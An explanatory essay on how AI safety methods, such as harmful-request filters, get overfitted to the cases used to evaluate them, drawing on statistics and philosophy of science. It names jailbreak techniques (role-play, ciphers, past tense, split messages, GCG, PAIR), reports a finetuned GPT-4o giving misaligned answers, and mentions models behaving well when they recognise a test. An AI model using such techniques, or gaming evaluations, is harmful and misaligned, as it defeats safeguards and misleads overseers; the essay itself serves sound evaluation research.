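# Researcher overfitting: when AI safety methods are tuned on the cases used to evaluate them

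## What is researcher overfitting in safety research?

Researcher overfitting happens when researchers' own choices and revisions fit a method to the particular cases they use to check it. The method then does worse on new cases than its score suggests. In AI safety, the method might be a filter for harmful requests, a lie detector for language models or a procedure for training a model to refuse, and the cases are usually a list of known failures, prompts or attacks. This can happen without anyone cheating or training a model on the cases.

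Suppose a company uses a filter to block harmful requests to its chatbot. The filter is an off-the-shelf language model with written instructions on what to block, plus a few pattern-matching rules. The first version misses some harmful requests, and the team collects 60 of them, ten of each of six kinds: requests hidden in role-play, written in a less common language, written in cipher, phrased in the past tense ("how did people use to make..."), split over several messages, or buried in a document that the chatbot has to summarise. The team runs the filter on these 60 requests, reads the ones it still misses, rewrites an instruction or adds a rule, and runs it again, keeping the changes that help. The team also checks that ordinary requests still get through, since a filter that blocked everything would catch all 60. After some weeks, the filter blocks nearly all of the 60, and the team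 reports that score as evidence that it blocks harmful requests in general.

### Overfitting without training

Overfitting means fitting particular cases so closely that performance on new cases is worse than the score on those cases suggests. In the textbook version, a model memorises its training data. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a list posted in 2005 by the machine-learning researcher John Langford and republished by KDnuggets in 2015 as *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them*, includes several forms that involve no memorising by a model. In one of these, "human-loop overfitting", a person acts as part of the learning algorithm, for example by looking at patterns in the test examples before choosing a method, and nobody accounts for the overfitting that the person and computer produce together.

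The filter team's process is a loop of this kind. The language model inside the filter never changes, but the people who read the misses and write the rules pass information about the 60 requests into the filter. For example, they might write a rule to block any request that asks the chatbot to play a retired chemist, because one of the ten role-play requests featured a retired chemist. The blog mathbabe (2011) makes the general point that if you look at test results before you have finalized your model, the test set is part of your training set.

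The useful distinction is whether a case influenced the method. Development cases are the failures, prompts or attacks that the researchers looked at, or received scores on, while building the method. A case can influence the method through its score alone. For example, if the team never reads a request but keeps a rule because the total score rose when the filter caught that request, the request has still shaped the filter. A held-out case is one that played no part in development.

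Revising prompts can be enough to cause researcher overfitting. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studies systems of several language-model agents that check whether the evidence supports a claim. Two versions of the prompts each got 16 of the 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out examples because one version's gain in development did not carry over. This is a difference of about ten examples in a single project, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is, but it shows that development scores can fail to distinguish a better version from a worse one.

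Researchers also choose how to measure their results. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which presents an oversight layer for off-the-shelf models, describes a case similar to the filter example. The researchers read the failures of their second version and found that many attacks labelled successful had failed: the model had only summarised a document and mentioned the instruction hidden in it, and the judge (a language model that labels the replies) had counted this as obeying. They also found that their automatic refusal detector agreed with the judge barely more often than chance. They changed the judge, wrote four redesigns of the system, and rejected all four after testing. Only then did they set aside 290 items that had not been read in any earlier step, "to get a clean measurement".

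Each of those steps looks sensible, and correcting a faulty judge is better than leaving it alone. But the team found the fault because it was reading failures. A team with a flattering score has less reason to look for faults, so its judge's mistakes may survive. Another safety paper, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reports that one of its main comparisons used a test set of 200 prompts that the researchers had also used during development. Readers can therefore discount the result, though they can't know by how much.

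### What the score on 60 requests can support

A reader might take the filter team's score as support for any of three claims:

1. The filter blocks these 60 requests.
2. The filter blocks new requests of the same six kinds, such as a role-play scenario that nobody on the team has read.
3. The filter blocks harmful requests of kinds that played no part in its development.

The "kinds" here are failure classes, groups of failures that share a cause or form. The boundaries between classes are partly a matter of judgement (a past-tense request in Swahili could fit in either of two), but the three claims need very different evidence.

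The score is nearly enough on its own to establish the claim about these 60 requests. It is also some evidence about new requests of the same classes, but it probably overstates how well the filter would do on them, and the team cannot tell by how much without testing fresh requests. It is very weak evidence about new classes, because the same score could have come from either six narrow patches, one per class, or a filter that is good at recognizing harmful requests in general.

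The term "held-out" does not specify which of these claims a test supports, but researchers sometimes make this clear. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch that restores safe behaviour in models after further training has weakened it. The researchers used about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark to construct the patch and the other 40% to test it. Because both parts came from the same benchmarks, the paper says the result measures "within-suite generalization rather than transfer to a different prompt distribution". These held-out prompts therefore test the second claim but not the third. The same is true of the 290 fresh items in *Enmo Safety*, which came from benchmarks the team was already using.

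Safety claims usually need the third, because people who want a harmful answer choose how to ask for it and try another way when one stops working. The security company Sangfor has seen this with its guardrail model, a separate classifier that decides whether to block a request or an answer. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the threats that most often get past it in production are new jailbreak techniques (ways of phrasing a request so that a model drops its safeguards) and categories of harm that the guardrail did not address, such as requests for help with running gambling. This is one vendor's experience with one product, but one would expect the same wherever attackers can adapt.

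*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws a related distinction between "behavioral safety", the refusal of specific formulations, and "structural safety", the avoidance of harm however someone words the request. The paper cites published attacks that get round refusals by using the past tense, another language, an encoding or role-play. If changing the tense is enough to get an answer, the refusal depended on the wording. The filter team has covered all four of these methods, but the 60 requests don't test how the filter would handle a new one.

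Some safety claims are narrower. A team that reports "we have fixed these 60 misses" needs only the first claim, and re-running old failures after each update is a good way to notice when one comes back. The second claim may be enough for a filter that receives a steady stream of near-identical spam. The filter team committed itself to the third claim by saying "in general".

### Three different problems

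Researcher overfitting differs from fraud, which means reporting what one knows to be false. The filter team reports a true score but concludes too much from it. Researcher overfitting also differs from leakage, in which test material enters a model's training data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that evaluators of models trained on web text can neither know nor control whether this has happened. The filter team's model may never have been trained on the 60 requests. A third problem arises when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. The misleading score then comes from the model's behaviour, and could arise even if the researchers had made every choice in advance.

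### Where the idea comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) gave the name "researcher degrees of freedom" to choices a study leaves open, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and what to control for. To show the effect of these choices, they had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. Using real participants and legitimate statistics, they obtained a statistically significant result that the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth. In simulations, four common kinds of flexibility together raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to about 61%.

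They blamed the ambiguity of such decisions and the ordinary wish for a significant result, not dishonesty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that many researchers, themselves included, admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance, and thought it was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong. Their main remedy was for researchers to describe everything they had done. One journal's editorial board rejected even this, partly for fear of reducing the joy scholars find in their work.

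Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, extended the argument to researchers who run only one analysis, who they worried would think the criticism did not apply to them. A researcher who fixes all the choices about exclusions, measures and comparisons (φ) before seeing the data (*y*) computes a test *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who goes "fishing" computes the test under many different choices and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken thought that the psychologists they were criticising ran a single test but let the data suggest which one, computing *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). With different data, the psychologists would have run a different test, and it would have seemed just as reasonable.

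Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a short mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either pattern would count as support for the theory, even though the researcher ran only one test and did not search through several for a favorable result. The forking paths are the other reasonable choices the researcher could have made had the results looked different, and they make the reported result weaker evidence.

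The filter team does some of both. It runs version after version on the same 60 requests and keeps the best, which is close to what Gelman and Loken call fishing, except that engineers do it openly and regard it as their job. The forking paths are in the decisions around that loop, such as whether a partial answer counts as a miss, whether a doubtful request belongs in the set, and when the filter is good enough to stop revising. The team may make each of these decisions only once and for a good reason, but after seeing the results.

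Listing the choices afterwards doesn't help much either. In "many-analyst" studies, separate teams work on the same question with the same data, and the organisers compare their answers. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites one such study from 2022 in which the choices the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation between results, while 95.2% remained unexplained.

Experiments on AI systems give researchers even more freedom to choose among setups. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Some combinations showed strong human-like anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many combinations without reporting them in the paper. Vaccaro argues that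 trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not necessarily wrong, but that readers need to know about it to weigh the result.

Machine learning researchers made the connection to psychology explicit in 2015. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treated p-hacking (running many analyses and reporting the significant ones) and the reuse of a test set as the same problem. In both, an analyst chooses the next question based on earlier answers from the same data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) credited Gelman and Loken and described the mechanism, which also applies to the filter team. Once a team changes its model because of a score on the holdout data, the model depends on those data, and the score is no longer an independent check.

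The evidence on how much harm this does in practice is mixed. Dwork and colleagues pointed to competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants often scored better on a reused test set than on a fresh one. Later, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two kinds of score in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found surprisingly little overfitting. When other researchers built new test sets for two widely used image collections, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes those drops largely to a shift in the kind of images, and less to overfitting to the old test sets.

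This is good evidence against assuming that every reused test is worthless, but it gives less support to the filter team's claim. If accuracy drops because the new cases differ somewhat from the old ones, the drop isn't evidence that the image researchers overfit to the old test. But a claim about new failure classes is a claim that the method will still work when the cases differ in this way. The Max Planck essay adds that the ranking of models tends to hold up on new data while their absolute scores do not, and "blocks harmful requests in general" is a claim about an absolute level. The filter team also learns more from each round than a competitor on a leaderboard does, because it reads the requests it missed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that a deliberate attacker can more easily get a misleading score from a benchmark when it returns more detailed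 scores, but leaves open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

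## How can honest, step-by-step development inflate a result?

A development score can rise above a method's true performance in at least four ways. Developers can keep the best of several versions, patch the method after reading its failures, choose how to measure success after seeing results, or run a single analysis that they would have run differently on different data. Most projects probably do several of these at once, but each needs a different remedy. For example, a larger set of test prompts makes a team much less likely to be fooled by a lucky version, but it does little about patching.

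### Keeping the best of several versions

Suppose the filter team writes 20 versions of its instructions, and each of them would block exactly 70% of harmful requests of the six known kinds if the team had an unlimited supply to test on. With only 60 requests, the versions' scores will differ by luck. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score on a sample and the true rate, is

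√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 percentage points. An average version blocks 42 of the 60, but some versions happen to suit this particular sample. The highest of 20 independent scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here is 11 points. The winner therefore reports about 81%, and on new prompts it goes back to 70%.

If a team tried five versions, the best would score about 77% on average, and if it used software to try a hundred, the best would score about 85%. Testing on more prompts reduces this inflation. With 600 prompts, the best of 20 versions would score about 73.5% on average.

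The example is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that no version is better than any other. In practice some are, and picking the top scorer is a sensible way to find them. If the versions' true rates varied about as much as the sampling noise, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version would remain on new prompts.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that one version missing a request doesn't change the probability that another will miss it. Twenty edits of the same instructions will mostly miss the same requests, so their scores differ less by chance. If the scores of every two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls from 11 points to about 8 at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 3.5 at 0.9.

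Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply the same reasoning to public rankings of language models. They ask how many unpublished versions a company could have tried before its lead over a rival stops being good evidence. Over the range of correlations they consider, a company that tried 27 related versions would need as large a lead as one that tried 5 to 19 independent versions.

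Versions can also be less alike than they seem. Yang and Chen examined five variants of one small model on two benchmarks. With all the questions pooled, the variants' answers correlated at about 0.90. But their overall scores correlated at only 0.46, because the overall score weighted both benchmarks equally and most of its noise came from the smaller one, where the variants disagreed more. The correlation between overall scores also depends on what counts as a new sample. It rose to 0.92 when they resampled the larger benchmark by subject instead of by question. The filter team would have the same problem if it averaged its six class scores equally but had 500 role-play requests and only ten in cipher, because luck on those ten would account for most of the noise in the overall score.

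The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people to vote between two models' answers. It let some companies test several private variants and publish only the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap wasn't evidence that one copy was better, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places.

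Choosing by a development score can also discard the better method. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from a Kaggle competition with public and private leaderboards. A reference entry that the author tested scored 0.856 in public and 0.832 in private. The author's best private score, 0.860, came from an entry that scored only 0.844 in public, so anyone choosing by public score would have discarded it. The gaps are small and this is one competition, so the example only illustrates the problem.

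### Patching the method after reading its failures

Yang and Chen's guarantee covers a fixed set of candidate versions. It excludes versions that developers produce in response to benchmark feedback, so it doesn't apply to the filter team, which writes each new version to catch what the last one missed.

When the team keeps a lucky version of the filter, only the score is wrong. Patching changes the filter and makes it better at the cases the team has read, but the improvement may not extend to other cases. Testing on fresh requests of the same six kinds would reveal that the rule about retired chemists is too narrow, because few of the new role-play requests would feature one. The same test would miss the limits of a rule that catches every sort of role-play request but nothing else.

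A bigger test doesn't solve this. Suppose that, after patching, the filter blocks 95% of requests of the six known kinds and 40% of harmful requests of other kinds. A test on fresh requests of the known kinds gives about 95%, with a standard error of about 3 points for 60 requests and about 0.3 for 6,000. The same increase in test size would cut the inflation from keeping the best of 20 versions from 11 points to about 1, because that inflation comes from sampling noise. The gap between 95% and 40% would remain, because the developers built the filter around the six known kinds, and testing more requests of those kinds only measures the 95% more precisely.

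Patching is still reasonable, because a miss can reveal a general fault. For example, requests split over several messages may get through because the filter checks only the latest message. If so, giving it the whole conversation would probably help against attacks nobody has listed yet. Blocking the phrase "now for step two" might raise the score just as much, but it wouldn't help against those attacks.

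Something similar can happen when developers train a model against a known attack. The developers of a defence called R2D2 trained it against GCG, an automated attack. GCG searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model start its answer with a set phrase, usually of the form "Sure, here...". According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), R2D2 also holds up relatively well against other attacks that aim for the set phrase. But it remains vulnerable to PAIR, an attack that relies much less on the phrase and uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request.

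Beyer and colleagues also measured the probability that various models assigned to a reply beginning "Sure, here's" when asked for a harmless blog post about a software library. Many of the models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability. The researchers think this is probably because similar phrases had appeared in the training data. Such a model can look robust against any attack that tries to make it begin with that phrase, even if it would give the same harmful answer with a different opening. The test used a single prompt, so its result is only suggestive.

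*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) catalogues 44 practices that can undermine a reported result without amounting to fraud, including several of these habits. In "whack-a-mole", developers watch for particular failures and train them away one at a time, much as the filter team does with its rules. "Over-hyping" means further tuning a method's settings (hyperparameters) after seeing its test results.

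"Meta-contamination" is less obvious because it can affect a team that has never looked at the test. It happens when the team adopts a design or settings that earlier researchers chose with the test's help. Suppose the filter team publishes its instructions, and another company copies them and runs them once on the same 60 requests. Even though the company never revised the instructions or looked at the requests beforehand, its score of 95% is no better as evidence than the original team's, because the instructions were already fitted to those requests.

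Leech and colleagues warn that their examples show what can happen, but not how often. A reader who recognises whack-a-mole in a safety paper has reason to ask for a different test, but has not shown that the result is wrong.

### Choosing how to measure after seeing results

Someone who tests a model's resistance to jailbreaks has to choose the prompts, configure the attack, and decide how the model generates answers and which answers count as harmful. Beyer and colleagues examine these choices and measure how much some of them change the result.

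Commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 prompts. Researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, with little or no explanation of how they chose them. With samples this small, luck can substantially change the measured success rate. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

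The researchers ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several setups that a careful researcher might use. The setups differed in details such as the template that marks who is speaking and the numerical precision of the model. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In a separate experiment on Llama 2, failing to account for one whitespace token cut the success rate from 91% to 63%. Mistakes like this usually raise no error message, and the developer of a defence might not look for one because a lower success rate makes the defence look better.

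Most studies generate the model's answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Real chatbots usually pick with some randomness. Beyer and colleagues give no figure of their own for the effect of this difference, but they cite work in which models that looked robust under greedy decoding produced harmful content a significant fraction of the time under more realistic settings.

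Two widely used automated judges, compared on about 5.3 million answers, gave success rates that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The differences were uneven enough that switching judges could change which model or defence came out ahead.

Human labels can also change whether a difference between models is statistically significant. In a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4 times in 1,000 if the models were equally safe (p ≈ 0.004). Human checking gave 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the automated judge's figures from a published chart, and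 they stress that the original study's conclusions remain well supported because it also used larger internal datasets.

These measurements show how far a result can move, but they aren't evidence that anyone picked the convenient option. Beyer and colleagues mostly treat the variation as noise, and I think that is fair for choices researchers make in advance, which can hurt their result as easily as help it. But a team that settles on the template or the judge after seeing scores can choose a result from the range of 71% to 85%, and can usually find a respectable reason for choosing either end.

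Small freedoms of this kind add up quickly. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, being able to choose between two outcome measures, or average them, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding the option of collecting ten more observations in each group of 20 after a disappointing first result raised it to 14.4%. The option of controlling for gender then raised it to 30.9%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions raised it to 60.7%.

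Deciding when to stop can produce many false positives by itself. In another of their simulations, a researcher starts with ten observations per group, tests each time one more is added to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50. In 22% of runs, this researcher finds an effect that doesn't exist. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop. The filter team does something similar if it keeps revising after a bad score and stops after a good one.

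The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms to look for an effect that does not exist. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, although the article alarmed psychologists by suggesting that most of them could be, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021).

The choice of evaluation questions can also inflate a result. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on a narrow task, writing insecure code, and found that it then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, for example about harming people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions in their main evaluation afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the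 time on those eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 pre-registered ones.

Because this study measured a failure, selecting the questions made a danger look more common, whereas selecting test cases for a filter would make the filter look safer. The failure was real, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o using 240 new prompts in eight categories, though it appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they tried. Their prompts are unfinished sentences for the model to complete, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 20% or the 6%. They also generated many of the prompts with a language model and filtered them by hand, which involves choices of its own. The clearest evidence of selection is therefore the gap between 20% and 6% within the original study. Even there, the eight questions may have been better at bringing out the behaviour, which is fine for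 showing that it exists but not for estimating how common it is.

### Running one analysis that would have been different

The forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe can inflate a result even if a team builds one version, tests it once and runs one analysis. Suppose the filter team compares a new version with an old one that is equally good. The team notices in the results that the new version seems to have gained most on the cipher requests. This seems important because ciphers are a hard test of whether a filter understands what it reads, so the team runs a single significance test on those requests.

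If the largest apparent gain had been in role-play, the team would have tested role-play instead. In an idealised case with six independent classes and a 5% threshold, testing only the class with the largest gain has a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That is about five times the rate the team expects from running one test.

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can inflate a result without being aware of the other analyses they could have run. In one of their examples, a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. In response to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But the hypothesis did not specify which days to compare. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility. Another study in the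 same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Either rule is defensible, and a researcher who adopted one after seeing the data could sincerely feel that it was the only sensible choice.

A p-value depends on what researchers would have done with data that nobody has observed. It gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect and the study were repeated many times, so calculating it requires knowing how the researchers would have analysed the data in each repetition. For this reason, Gelman and Loken think it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, though they accept that this sounds odd. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, thought the American Statistical Association had not gone far enough when it asked researchers to disclose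 how many analyses they had conducted and which ones, because researchers who honestly report only one might still have chosen a different analysis if the data had been different.

Researchers could also reply that their analysis naturally depended on the data, because a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this. They say the finding can stand as an exploratory result, but the researchers can no longer claim that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time.

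Statisticians can sometimes correct for choices of this kind. Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, imagine two analysts looking for mutations that make HIV resistant to a drug, using the same data on 633 cases. One starts by screening the mutations individually, and the other starts with a model of all 91. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce different lists of important mutations, and the standard p-values for either list would be invalid. Their correction compares the result only with hypothetical datasets that would have led the analyst to the same choice. This uses up some of the information in the data, and the analyst must declare each look at the data that influenced the analysis. The correction is feasible when each look is a calculation that a computer can repeat. The filter team probably could not use it, because nobody can say which rule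 an engineer would have thought of after reading a different 60 requests.

All this matters less when the effect is large. Gelman and Loken say that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. Beyer and colleagues say something similar about small safety datasets, citing a study that needed only 50 prompts to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. If the filter went from blocking 12 of the 60 requests to blocking 57, no plausible choice of judge or subset would explain the whole improvement, though the filter might still improve less on requests that the team had not read.

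## Why does it matter that a method was built to fit the cases it passes?

Suppose two teams end up with identical filters. The first team wrote its filter before anyone had collected the 60 requests, ran it on them once, and found that it blocked 57. The second team read the requests and patched its filter until it blocked 57. The two filters will block the same requests from now on, so why would anyone trust the second result less?

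Philosophers of science would call the first result a prediction and the second an accommodation. A theory accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to, even if the data were already known. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about it well before Einstein explained it, yet people often count it as a prediction of general relativity because it seemingly played no part in how he built the theory. Development cases and held-out cases likewise differ in whether they were used to build the method.

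Philosophers have long argued over whether predictions deserve extra credit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason provides the extra support, so a lucky guess gets no extra support from being made before the result is known.

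Keynes's point partly explains the puzzle of the two filters. A reader who knows the filters are identical can count the first team's result as evidence for both. The order matters when the reader has only the second team's score and must infer what kind of filter produced it.

### When fitting known data is fine

Data can sometimes support a theory that someone built to fit them, so some philosophers go too far in holding that they never can. Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the theory. But if someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that 30% are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though the hypothesis came from the draws. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) has a plainer example, which Douglas and Magnus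 retell in *State of the field*. Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Mayo traced the mistake to the phrase "no matter what", which can mean either "whatever the data are" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true". Suppose a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the students' results. The calculated average would fit the results whatever they were, but a wrong average would not fit them. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and by this standard the average passes a very severe test.

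The filter team's high score is weak evidence for its claim. The team kept patching until the score was high, so it would have reached a high score on almost any 60 requests, whether or not the filter blocks harmful requests in general. The 60 requests are also not a random sample of all the harmful requests that people will ever think of, whereas the tickets in the urn example are drawn at random from the urn that the hypothesis describes.

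### Hitchcock and Sober's answer

Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. Their argument concerns noisy data, where a good theory will almost never fit perfectly. A theorist who insists on a near-perfect fit ends up fitting the noise.

They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming hers. In outline, the case for trusting Penny's theory rests on two comparisons of probability:

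1. Penny's theory is more likely to fit the second part of the data if she balanced fit against simplicity than if she overfitted the first part. Her success is therefore evidence that she struck a balance, and that her theory will keep predicting well.
2. Annie's theory would fit the second part closely even if she had overfitted, because she had that part in front of her. Her close fit is therefore not the same reassurance.

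The second comparison is harder to defend. Critics have questioned whether there is good reason to accept both of the inequalities the argument needs. Annie had more data than Penny, and an equally careful scientist is less likely to mistake noise for a pattern when she has more data. Whether Annie's close fit is a warning sign depends on how she works, which the story leaves out.

However, readers know how the filter team works, and nothing in its loop of patching and re-scoring penalizes narrow rules. The doubt about Annie is a good reason not to distrust everyone who has seen the data, but it is a weak defense of this team.

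Hitchcock and Sober also describe cases in which history stops mattering. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or theories whose risk of overfitting anyone can calculate, it makes no difference who saw what. The calculation they have in mind is the Akaike Information Criterion, which Forster and Sober, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), had applied to the problem of fitting a curve to data points. It estimates how well a model will predict new data as

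log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of quantities that the scientist can adjust to fit the data. An extra adjustable quantity has to raise the first term by more than 1 to earn its place.

Nobody can do this calculation for a filter written in English. Six rules might count as six adjustable quantities, but the team could join them with "or" and call them one. Douglas and Magnus note a similar problem in curve-fitting, where someone can turn a complicated curve into a model with one adjustable quantity by fixing all the other values beforehand, and no formal rule decides when this is legitimate. They also say that no comparable formula exists for explanatory theories, which scientists can overfit to known phenomena much as they overfit curves to points. So a reader usually can't tell from the rules alone whether the filter is overfitted, and has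 to rely partly on how the team built it or on how it does with new requests.

Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each of their cases.

### An advantage of fitting data that already exist

Dellsén argues that accommodation, or forming a hypothesis after collecting the data, also has an advantage. Scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to distort the data to confirm it, while those who form a hypothesis afterward can simply change it to fit the data. The distortion need not be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, because electric sparks looked slightly brighter to him than they should have. More than 40 French scientists then reported seeing the same effect, which did not exist.

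In Dellsén's formal version, a reader's confidence in a hypothesis H depends on confidence in the reported data D:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose H is 80% likely if the data are accurate and 30% likely if they are not. A reader who is 98% sure of the data should give H a probability of 79%, and one who is 90% sure should give it 75%. With these made-up numbers, being surer of the data adds only four percentage points, and a modest difference in the risk of overfitting would outweigh that.

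According to Dellsén, accommodation is better if the reader already knows how reliable the method of building the hypothesis was but doesn't know whether the data are sound, and prediction is better in the reverse case. Usually the reader is unsure about both. Dellsén sees no obvious way to tell which advantage is greater then, and doesn't claim that accommodation is better overall.

In practice, a safety team that finishes its filter and then collects its own "new" requests may unintentionally pick ones the filter can handle, or label the awkward ones harmless. A team that collects its requests before it has a filter avoids this temptation, but only if it also leaves the labels alone. If it decides after each run whether a partial answer counts as a miss, it is adjusting the data to fit the filter as well as tuning the filter.

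### Six patches or one mechanism

Patrick Maher's thought experiment about coin tosses shows why a successful prediction can be impressive. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have some reliable method, however strange that would be.

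Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who only watched them then seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that the important question is whether the theory is an "arbitrary conjunction", a list of claims in which evidence for one does not support the others. Theories built to fit known data are often lists of this kind, while theories that predict well usually are not.

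A filter made of six patches is such a list. If the role-play patch works, that is no evidence that the cipher patch will work, and the success of either patch is no evidence about how the filter will handle a seventh kind of request.

Now suppose another team has a filter that also blocks 57 of the 60. Its language model reads the whole conversation, writes one plain sentence about what the chatbot's answer would let the user do, and judges that sentence. The team's explanation is that all six kinds of request got past earlier filters for the same reason: those filters judged a message's wording, which each kind of request changed while still asking for the same help.

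The 60 requests can't separate the two filters, because both block 57. The filters should perform differently on kinds of requests that neither team has seen, such as harmful requests laid out as a table with blank cells for the chatbot to fill in. If the second team's explanation is right, its filter should block these about as often as the other six kinds, or roughly 95% of the time. The patched filter has no rule for tables, so it should do about as well as it would on any unfamiliar kind, say 40%. If the second team's filter then blocked nine out of ten such requests, that result would be about 200 times as likely under a true rate of 95% as under a rate of 40%. The evidence would actually be weaker than that, since ten requests of one kind tend to be blocked or missed together.

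The explanation also implies that the filter should fail in certain cases. It should miss a request in a cipher that the chatbot can read but the filter's model can't, and a harmful project split across several accounts, since no single conversation reveals the purpose. If the filter blocked the unreadable cipher anyway, the team would have to consider whether it was reacting to something else, such as strange-looking text.

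John Worrall's account of evidence, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain the difference. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's system this follows from the central idea, because the Earth moves too and periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's system could reproduce the effect only by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, and adjusting them to fit. Worrall says that data used to set an adjustable part of a theory support the adjusted version only if there is separate evidence for the theory's central idea. The first team can use the role-play requests to decide what its role-play rule should contain, but the requests give little reason to think that a list of rules is a good way to recognise harm.

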